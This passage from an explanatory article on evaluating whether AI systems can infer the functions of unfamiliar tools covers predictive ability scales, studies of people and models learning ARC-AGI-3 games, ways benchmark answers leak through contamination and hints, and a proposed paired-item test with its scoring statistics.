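Their second test shows how a profile can go wrong. One team invented 30 agents with known strengths and weaknesses and simulated their results on a set of object-permanence tasks. Another team, which did not know how the agents worked, tried to reconstruct their profiles and described about 75 percent of them correctly. It failed to spot the "fraudsters", which appeared to have object permanence but followed rules such as going to where the reward was last visible. A person who gives the right use for both versions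 of Ana's tool from memory presents the same difficulty. If an agent can pass the tests by using a shortcut, a profile built from its scores will mistake the shortcut for the ability, and the profile's predictions will fail in situations where the shortcut does not work.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues applied a similar idea to language models in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). They used 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. GPT-4o rated each question's demands on 18 scales, from logical reasoning to knowledge of the natural sciences. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

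One small reasoning model had an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. It scored 90.5 percent on a set of school mathematics problems, whose typical demands were 2 for quantitative and 1 for logical reasoning, and 13.3 percent on olympiad problems, whose demands were about 4 or 5. Both benchmarks are meant to test mathematical reasoning, but the score on one would have predicted the score on the other very poorly.

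The researchers trained a separate program for each of 15 language models. Each program estimated the chance that its model would answer a question correctly from the question's 18 demand levels and a rating of how hard the answer was to guess. The researchers measured each program's accuracy by its AUROC, which is the probability that it gave a better chance of success to a randomly chosen question that the model got right than to a randomly chosen one that the model got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

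The table compares these programs with two alternatives that worked from the wording of the questions. The figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted towards the more accurate ones.

| Questions to predict | From demand levels | From a numerical summary of the words | From a language model trained on the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from known tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Questions from unseen tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
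| Questions from unseen benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

All three did well on familiar benchmarks. On unseen benchmarks, the numerical summary was no better than guessing, while the demand levels kept much of their predictive value. Even so, an AUROC of 0.75 means that the program ranked one pair in four the wrong way round. It also did worse with some of the stronger models among the 15 tested, all of which are now old. On unseen benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.83 for GPT-4o but 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, a more accurate reasoning model. Zhou and colleagues think this is partly because the benchmarks contained too few questions that were hard for such models.

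These forecasts are based on a system's record on other tasks, not on whether it has a world model. They would predict success for a system that relied on associations wherever associations had worked before. Knowing how the system reached its answers should matter most when an association no longer holds in a new task, as when the pin is moved.

### Function inference as a predictor

There is no evidence that a system good at inferring the functions of unfamiliar objects also does well in other unfamiliar situations, though this is natural to expect. *Scales++* (2025) uses the scales of Zhou and colleagues and lists their dimensions, none of which is function inference. The closest is spatial reasoning, which most of the 20 benchmarks hardly required. In the version published in *Nature* in 2026, Zhou and colleagues add that the scales do not yet cover multimodal systems or robots, the systems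 for which function inference should matter most.

Burden and colleagues' profiles include object permanence, a similar ability in that it also concerns how physical things behave. Including it helped to explain why particular agents failed. But those agents were simulated, and the researchers compared their full model with average scores, not with the same model without object permanence, so the comparison does not show how much this one ability contributed.

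To show that function inference helps predict behaviour, researchers would have to predict many systems' results on separate tasks twice, once from general abilities alone and once with a function-inference score added. If the score didn't improve the predictions, it would only be another measure of general ability. Any improvement might also depend heavily on the task. It could be large for choosing a tool from a picture and small for using one, since robots often fail with new tools even when people have told them which part to use.

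### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games that comes closer to testing behaviour in situations that are really new. The player sees a grid of coloured shapes and can press keys or click, but receives no instructions and has to work out both the rules and the aim by playing. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026), people said what they were thinking as they played 25 of these games. The researchers analysed 144 completed games from 64 people and compared them with 250 published attempts by AI models.

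They catalogued 354 mechanisms, such as a green support that disappears when the player clicks on it. For each attempt, they recorded when the player first triggered a mechanism and when the player first showed that they understood it correctly. A player who understands a mechanism before triggering it has inferred its function, because they have not yet seen what it does. In one game, for example, a participant identified a green spot as the goal about ten moves before reaching it.

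Both people and AI systems rarely recognised a mechanism before triggering it. People did so in 57 of 1,425 cases (4.0 percent), while the figure for the AI systems ranged from 5.6 to 13.2 percent. The models wrote their reasoning down, whereas people left many thoughts unspoken, so the comparison doesn't show that the models had better foresight. Some of the early recognitions also drew on earlier levels of the same game.

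Because the designers invented the games, the games are at the fourth step of the novelty scale for a first-time player, though they build on familiar ideas about objects and space. About a quarter of the human attempts and a fifth of the successful AI attempts included a comparison with something outside the game, such as peg solitaire. The 25 games are also public, so they would not be new to a model trained on material about them.

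Early recognition was not associated with success. The first four rows of the table show results for models playing directly. The last row shows results for GPT-6 Astra with an adapter, software that preserves more of the model's reasoning from one move to the next.

| System | Mechanisms recognised before triggering | Levels completed, out of 183 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 13.2% | 30 |
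| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 12.7% | 48 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.4% | 95 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.3% | 137 |
| GPT-6 Astra with adapter | 5.6% | 183 |

The ranking by foresight is the exact reverse of the ranking by success, probably because the weaker systems got stuck on early levels, where mechanisms may be easier to guess. The percentages also cover only mechanisms that a system both triggered and visibly recognised. The table is therefore not evidence that foresight does harm, but it doesn't support the idea that foresight predicts success either.

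The comparison between the last two rows is more informative because the underlying model is the same. GPT-6 Astra finished 12 of the 25 games without the adapter and all 25 with it. Part of the difference may be in how well the model retained what it had learned. Without the adapter, it later lost or abandoned a correct understanding of 55 out of 221 mechanisms, compared with 4 out of 132 with it. Yet the records showed a correct understanding of only 41 percent of the mechanisms with the adapter, compared with 78 percent without. An observer who judged the two set-ups by their stated understanding would therefore have wrongly expected the model to do better without the adapter. As Liu and colleagues point out, a system can succeed and leave little evidence of what it has understood.

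Schema is another set of tools that helps AI models build and test explicit models of a game. By September 2026, its makers were reporting scores of about 99 percent on the public games.

A player who understands every mechanism may still need many more actions to win. In levels where the records showed that players had recognised all the main mechanisms, people took another 95 actions on average to finish after that, and AI systems with supporting software took 49. Players could also understand how things moved without knowing the goal. The researchers noted 57 times when people were unsure of a level's goal, and 83 in the successful AI attempts.

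Unfamiliar situations also complicate the simple rule for predicting choice. At least 37 percent of people's actions, and 42 percent of those in the successful AI attempts, were wholly or partly meant to gather information. A robot with a strange tool might squeeze a pebble to find out how hard the jaws press, even though it has no use for a crushed pebble. To predict this, an observer would have to know what the robot is unsure about, as well as what it believes and wants.

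## How to test without contamination

Suppose a researcher photographs a nutcracker, writes a question about what it could do, and keeps both private until the test. No model can have trained on that photograph, but a model may have trained on thousands of pictures of other nutcrackers and nearly as many statements that jaws squeeze things. If the photograph also shows a bit of walnut shell and "cracking nuts" is one of four options, the model can choose the right answer with almost no information from the tool itself.

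An answer can leak in four ways. The model may have seen the test item itself, other objects of the same kind, or the same part paired with the same use, and the picture or answer options may contain hints. Keeping the test items private prevents only the first of these leaks.

### Four leaks

The best evidence of how much leaked items raise scores comes from mathematics. In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn existing problems into small programs that produce new versions and calculate the answers. Sixteen models averaged 84.5 percent on the original problems from a 2024 American competition and 70.3 percent on the new versions. On equally hard problems that had circulated much less, the models scored almost the same on both versions, so the rewriting itself had probably not made the problems harder.

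Objects that psychologists call "novel" may already appear in a model's training data. Horst and Hout (2016), in *The Novel Object and Unusual Name (NOUN) database*, provide 64 pictures of objects that people found unfamiliar and could not agree how to name. But most of these objects came from shops. A public list, the University of Sussex's *What are the NOUN Objects Really?*, identifies them as a bee hive trap, a pencil sharpener, a dog toy and other products. They are rare kinds, the third step of the novelty scale, and a model trained on enough shop catalogues may recognise them easily. Some people find them familiar too. For 36 of the objects, *Learnability Advantage of Segmental Repetitions in Word Learning* reports that, on average, 22 percent of people had seen a similar picture before and 37 percent could think of a name.

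Even an entirely new kind of object has parts, and a model may have learned what such parts usually do. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in mathematics. A model that has seen three school problems may have to reason about the fourth, but one that has seen 10,000 may solve the next by completing a familiar pattern, even though the new problem has not leaked in either case. Similarly, a model that has read about thousands of hinged jaws can answer "squeeze" for a jaw on a tool invented yesterday.

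Even when the object is new, the test itself can contain hints. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), one model scored 100 percent without pictures on a multiple-choice task about volume, because the task had a fixed layout. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) replaced pictures with visual noise, and models still answered about 95 percent of its ordinary questions correctly by relying on common associations. Asadi and colleagues found that naming a benchmark in the prompt raised models' scores significantly, which suggests that the models had learned something about it in training.

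Keeping a test secret doesn't stop a model from learning about nutcrackers, or what jaws do, from its training data. Secrecy may even make hints in the questions harder to find, since fewer outsiders can check for them. The test is also less certain to stay secret once it has been used, because a company that runs a model on its own servers receives every question.

### Pictures from an image generator

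Researchers can easily make pictures that no model has seen by using an image generator. About 90 percent of the pictures in PhysToolBench came from an OpenAI image model, according to Zhang and colleagues. Experts described each scene, the generator drew it, and experts checked the result. When the generator could not draw complex objects well, the researchers arranged and photographed real ones.

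This prevents a model from having seen the exact test items in training, but not from having seen the same kinds of object. An image generator can depict only what its training and the prompt supply. It can combine familiar elements in new ways, but a prompt for a cracked plunger produces a well-known object with a well-known fault. The generator is also most reliable for objects that appear often in its training data, so tests that rely on it will tend to leave out the strangest mechanisms.

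A more serious problem for function inference is that nothing ensures that an object in a generated picture could work physically. The generator can draw a pin that passes through only one of two bars, or a gear that meshes with nothing. Tür and colleagues checked 100 of their more elaborate alterations by hand and judged 18 noisy or otherwise unsuitable. The pictures were good enough for questions about names, but someone would have to build an invented object to check an answer about what it would do.

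A picture rendered from a three-dimensional model avoids this problem. Researchers can put the same model into a physics simulator or a 3D printer, so the object they test is the one in the picture. An image generator could still supply the background, such as a kitchen.

### Where new objects could come from

Researchers have made new objects by hand for decades, as in the Novel Tools test for brain-injured patients. *Flexibility in Problem Solving*, a study of toddlers, describes seven sets of puzzle boxes with a toy bee trapped inside. Each set came with one tool that worked and two that did not. The answers are certain because anyone can try the tools. But building such objects takes time, and each set yields only a few questions.

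Researchers could print some objects instead of building them. *A library for innovative category exemplars (ALICE) database* offers printable objects and asked people whether each was familiar and what they would call it. According to the Psychonomic Society's *New objects for new research*, people who saw the 30 objects could not agree on what they were, though one looked a bit like a rainbow and another a bit like a house. These responses are better evidence of novelty than the researchers' own opinion. However, the objects are made of geometric shapes and have no purpose, so researchers would first have to find out what each could do.

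A computer program can produce far more shapes than people can. Allen and colleagues, for example, generated thousands of random levels for their Virtual Tools game. A simulator can then calculate the correct answers, as programs do for Cheng and colleagues, whose results suggest how much checking this would need. Experts accepted all 220 of the competition problems they checked that kept the original calculation, but before repairs they accepted only 75 percent of the problems with a changed calculation. Changing how a mechanism works is more like changing the calculation.

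Most random shapes are also useless. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Tool Design from Scratch via Behavior-Aware Hierarchical Optimization*, made tools from a handle and a few types of block. In simulation, they typically had to try about 766,000 random combinations to find one that could turn a bolt. Their method, which learned from how far each failed tool got, typically needed about 12,000 attempts.

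A program that designs tools is a promising source of test objects. Researchers specified the result they wanted, such as a bolt turned to a certain angle, but not the kind of tool. The program searched for a structure and a way of moving it, then refined the shape of the best designs. The researchers checked designs in a second simulator and printed some of them. A robot arm used the printed tools to complete all four tasks: sweeping up balls, turning a bolt, scooping balls out of water, and driving in one nail and pulling out another.

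The tester would know which task had shaped each tool, but someone who saw only the finished tool would not. However, some scoops looked like spoons, some bolt-turners looked like wrenches, and one design resembled a claw hammer, presumably because these shapes work well and people found them too. A tester would have to discard these familiar designs and keep the stranger ones.

Where the first design comes from also matters. In *VLMgineer* (2025), Gao, Li and colleagues had a multimodal model propose tools for 12 tasks and then improve them over several rounds of simulation. In *RobotSmith* (2025), a model also proposes the tool, and a program then adjusts each dimension to between half and twice its original value. These methods may be better for equipping a robot, but they are worse for testing a model, because the model that proposed a shape associated it with the task, and another multimodal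 model may well do the same.

Patents describe real inventions and their intended purposes. *PatentLMM* (2025) collected about 355,000 patent drawings with their descriptions from more than 60,000 documents. Those drawings are too old for testing recent models, but researchers could collect newer ones the same way, using only patents published after a model's training data ends. However, many inventions are improvements to a known kind of object, and their inventors may have described them elsewhere before the patent was published. A patent also doesn't establish that the device works as intended.

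Museums have real objects that puzzle even experts. Abi Wilson's *Help us identify some mystery objects* shows seven from the Science and Industry Museum in Manchester, where Wilson was a curator. One is a crudely cast metal tool with a tapering head. Readers suggested it was for packing sand around a mould, soldering stained glass, supporting a weld or sealing shell casings. Smithsonian magazine's *Can You Help Identify This Museum's Mystery Artifacts?* adds two more suggestions, shaping molten glass and folding leather, and notes that nobody had confirmed any of them.

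Some of these readers were clearly inferring function from structure. One concluded from another object's dials, air tube and ring of holes that it was probably a laboratory siren, which measures the pitch of a sound by counting the turns of a spinning disc. Others thought it measured oxygen flow or lung capacity. But nobody can score a test without knowing the answer, and if a curator finds the answer, it will probably appear on the web.

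| Source | Novelty | Realism | Certainty of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects made by hand in a laboratory | High until researchers publish them | High | High, because people can try them |
| Shapes generated by a program | High for the whole, low for the parts | Low, unless someone prints them | High for whatever the simulator covers |
| Tools optimised in simulation for a hidden task | High, after discarding those that resemble known tools | Moderate; people can print them | High for the hidden task, lower for other tasks |
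| Inventions published after the training data ends | Mixed, since many improve a known kind | High | High for the intended purpose, lower for whether they work |
| Museum objects of unknown purpose | High for most people | High | None for the purpose |

For a large test, it seems best to use tools optimised for a hidden task, and to print some of them and try them by hand. These tools suit questions about affordances better than questions about design function, because no person shaped them with a purpose in mind.

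### Detecting contamination

Researchers have also developed ways to tell whether a model has trained on a test. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained multimodal models on two benchmarks and then checked which methods could detect this. Their own method changes the picture so that a different option becomes correct. For example, a speed limit sign might change from 35 to 45 while the rest of the scene stays much the same.

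Before the deliberate training, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 62 percent on one benchmark's original questions and 78 percent on the changed ones, which were somewhat easier. After training on the benchmark three times, it scored 99 percent on the originals and 56 percent on the changed questions. The researchers treat any lower score on the changed questions than on the originals as a sign of contamination. This rule correctly classified every version of the two models on that benchmark, while older methods, such as rotating the answer options, missed some contaminated versions.

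The rule would be harder to interpret in a test of function. A model that has never seen Ana's tool but recognises nutcrackers would also do well on the original and badly on the version with the moved pin. The drop would look like evidence of a leaked item, even though the model was relying on its knowledge of nutcrackers. Park and colleagues' method also depends on an image generator that can make the right change. After they removed edited images that did not clearly support one answer, 440 of 765 questions remained in one benchmark and 478 of 1,500 in the other.

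Another approach is to check how well a model predicts a test item for signs that it was trained on that item. *Multimodal Evaluation of Russian-language Architectures* (2025) compares a model's prediction errors on the original text with its errors on slightly altered versions, taking the accompanying picture, video or sound into account. A detector learns to recognise contamination by comparing a model with a copy that the researchers trained on the test. This works fairly well, but it requires access to the prediction errors, which companies may not provide.

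Developers who control the training data can remove test items before training. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) discards a training example only when both its picture and its text closely match a test item, since either match alone may be harmless. The paper acknowledges that this filter cannot remove what the underlying language model had already memorised. The filter would also miss a shop's photograph of the same tool with a different caption, which could be enough to teach a model what kind of tool it is.

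Methods that look for exact wording can miss a leaked item that has been paraphrased. Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Reasoning*, therefore make a model answer immediately, without written reasoning, and compare its results on the original problems and on versions with new numbers. A model that has memorised the answers does much better on the originals. However, the published method covers text problems with numbers, and even an observer who has never seen the test item can often recognise an object's function immediately.

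All of these methods look for leaked test items. None could show that a model knows what jaws are for, and it would be odd to call that knowledge cheating. The remaining leaks depend on how researchers design the test.

### A proposed test

The following procedure is a proposal assembled from published methods, not an established test.

1. *Make the objects.* Choose a few dozen jobs, and use a search like Chen and colleagues' to find tools for them, without a language model suggesting shapes. Show the tools to a group of people and ask what each one is. Discard any tool that they agree on or can easily name.

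2. *Make the pairs.* Change one feature of each tool, such as the position of a pin or the angle of a blade, so that it becomes suitable for a different job. Try both versions on the same four jobs in a simulator. A2-VLA already includes a program that can swap tools, change their working parts and observe the contact and the result. Keep a pair only if each version can do exactly one of the four jobs, and not the same one.

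3. *Check the answers in reality.* Repeat the trials in a second simulator, then print a sample of the pairs and let people try them. A single success shows that a tool can do a job, but a failure may only mean that the simulator tried the wrong movement. The claim that a tool can't do something therefore needs more checking than the claim that it can.

4. *Make the pictures.* Render both versions from the same angles, in the same light and in front of the same background. State the size, the material and whose hand or gripper will hold the tool, because a picture can't show these reliably.

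5. *Write the questions.* The first question is which of the four jobs this tool could do, with identical wording and options for both versions. The second is about the mechanism, for example how far the jaws move when the handles close by 1 cm. The third asks what would happen after a specific change, such as moving the pin 5 cm towards the jaws. Ask the last two only after recording the answer about use, since they hint at which feature matters. Also ask where the pin is, to distinguish a failure to see it from a failure to understand what it does.

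6. *Look for hints.* Before the test, train a text-only model on some of the questions and see whether it can answer the rest, as Brown and colleagues recommend. A similar check with a simple picture classifier could reveal whether, say, all the tools for lifting happen to have longer handles. Then give the models being tested the questions without pictures.

7. *Test people.* Give a new group of people the same pictures, questions and number of attempts as the models. Let some of them handle the printed tools as well, to show how much the pictures leave out.

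8. *Fix the scoring in advance.* Write down the pass mark, what counts as an answer and how many attempts each system gets. Count a pair as solved only if both answers about use are right.

9. *Use each item once.* Ask about the two versions in separate conversations, so that a model can't compare them. After the test, publish the items and make new ones for the next.

The control without pictures needs several versions. *Learning to Look* (2026) compares a real picture with no picture and with the wrong picture. Some models can't run without a picture, so *HumanVQA* (2026) gave those a plain grey one. Its models scored between 49 and 60 percent without the picture and between 57 and 94 percent with it. It would also make sense to run the control both with and without telling the model that the picture is missing, because Asadi and colleagues found that this affects the score.

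The matched pairs are a further control because the wording is the same for both versions of a tool, so a system can't work out from the words alone when to change its answer. The pairs are a better control than the part-naming questions in Sattigeri's benchmark, which GPT-5 could answer just as well without pictures.

Using each item once prevents the item from leaking, but a model can still learn patterns in how the items are generated. Brown and colleagues describe a video model trained on 10,000 questions made with the same templates as a benchmark but from different scenes. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them, so most of the improvement came from learning these patterns. A test of function would periodically need new jobs, new types of part and new ways of joining them, not just new combinations of the same parts.

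### Counting pairs instead of items

With four options, a system that guesses has a 1 in 4 chance of being right about each version of a tool. Its chance of being right about both is

1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, or 6.25 percent.

A system that judges by overall appearance does worse. It calls both versions of Ana's tool a nutcracker, which is right for only one of them. If it makes the same mistake with every pair, it scores 50 percent on single items, twice what guessing would give, but 0 percent on pairs.

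There is also a limit on how well a system can do if it doesn't notice the difference between the versions at all. Suppose it gives the first version's right answer with probability *a* and the second version's right answer with probability *b*, whichever version it sees. These are different answers to the same question, so *a* + *b* can't be more than 1. The chance of solving the pair is

*a* × *b* ≤ 1/4,

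and it reaches a quarter only when the system divides its guesses equally between the two right answers. A system could do this by ruling out the two options that neither version suits.

| How the system answers | Items right | Pairs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses among all four options | 25% | 6.25% |
| Goes by overall look | 50% | 0% |
| Rules out two options, then guesses | 50% | 25% |
| Is right about each version 80% of the time, independently | 80% | 64% |

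Forty pairs are enough, by the usual standards, to distinguish a system that can solve 20 percent of pairs from one that guesses among all four options. On average, the guesser would solve 2.5 pairs and the better system 8. If the pass mark is 6, the guesser has a 3.7 percent chance of passing and the better system has an 84 percent chance. With 100 pairs and a pass mark of 13, these chances are about 1 percent and 97 percent.

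A system could solve up to 25 percent of pairs by ruling out two options and ignoring the feature that matters. A score of 20 percent therefore would not show that a system responds to that feature, even though it is higher than pure guessing would produce. The score has to be reliably above 25 percent. With 100 pairs, this means solving at least 33, which a system at the 25 percent limit would do only about 4.5 percent of the time. A system that can solve 40 percent of pairs would reach 33 about 94 percent of the time.

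These figures treat the pairs as independent. If all 100 were variations on four mechanisms, a system could pass by understanding two of them, and the true uncertainty would be much larger. A set of 100 pairs covering many mechanisms is better than 1,000 covering a few. If a model scores clearly above 25 percent on pairs without the pictures, something is wrong with the test, such as a file name that reveals the version or a conversation in which the model can see its earlier answer.

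### What a pass would leave open

A system that passed would still recognise parts such as hinges, edges and handles, and have some information about what each usually does. This knowledge isn't contamination, since people rely on it too. An adult who had never seen a hinge or a handle would probably do badly on this test. Both versions of a tool have the same parts, so a system could not reliably solve the pair from the function of each part alone.

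A system might still remember arrangements of parts, like a person who has handled both bolt cutters and salad tongs. The questions about distances and changes make this less likely. A system that gave the right distances for many pin positions, including unusual ones, would have either a model of the mechanism or a memory detailed enough to produce nearly the same predictions. Transfer tests with animals don't settle this question either.

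Some systems could also pass by writing their own simulator. GPT-6 Astra rebuilt scenes in a simulator when it was part of A2-VLA, and a model that can run code could do something similar with a picture of a tool. A pass would then be weak evidence of what the model can predict unaided. Testers should decide in advance whether to allow code, and report results with and without it separately.

The test would also miss anything the simulator doesn't model. If every tool in it is rigid, a system could pass without knowing that a wax screw bends or that a rubber hook drops a keyring. Pairs of objects that look identical except for the surface of the material could test for this knowledge, but only if the simulator models soft materials well or someone makes and tries both versions.
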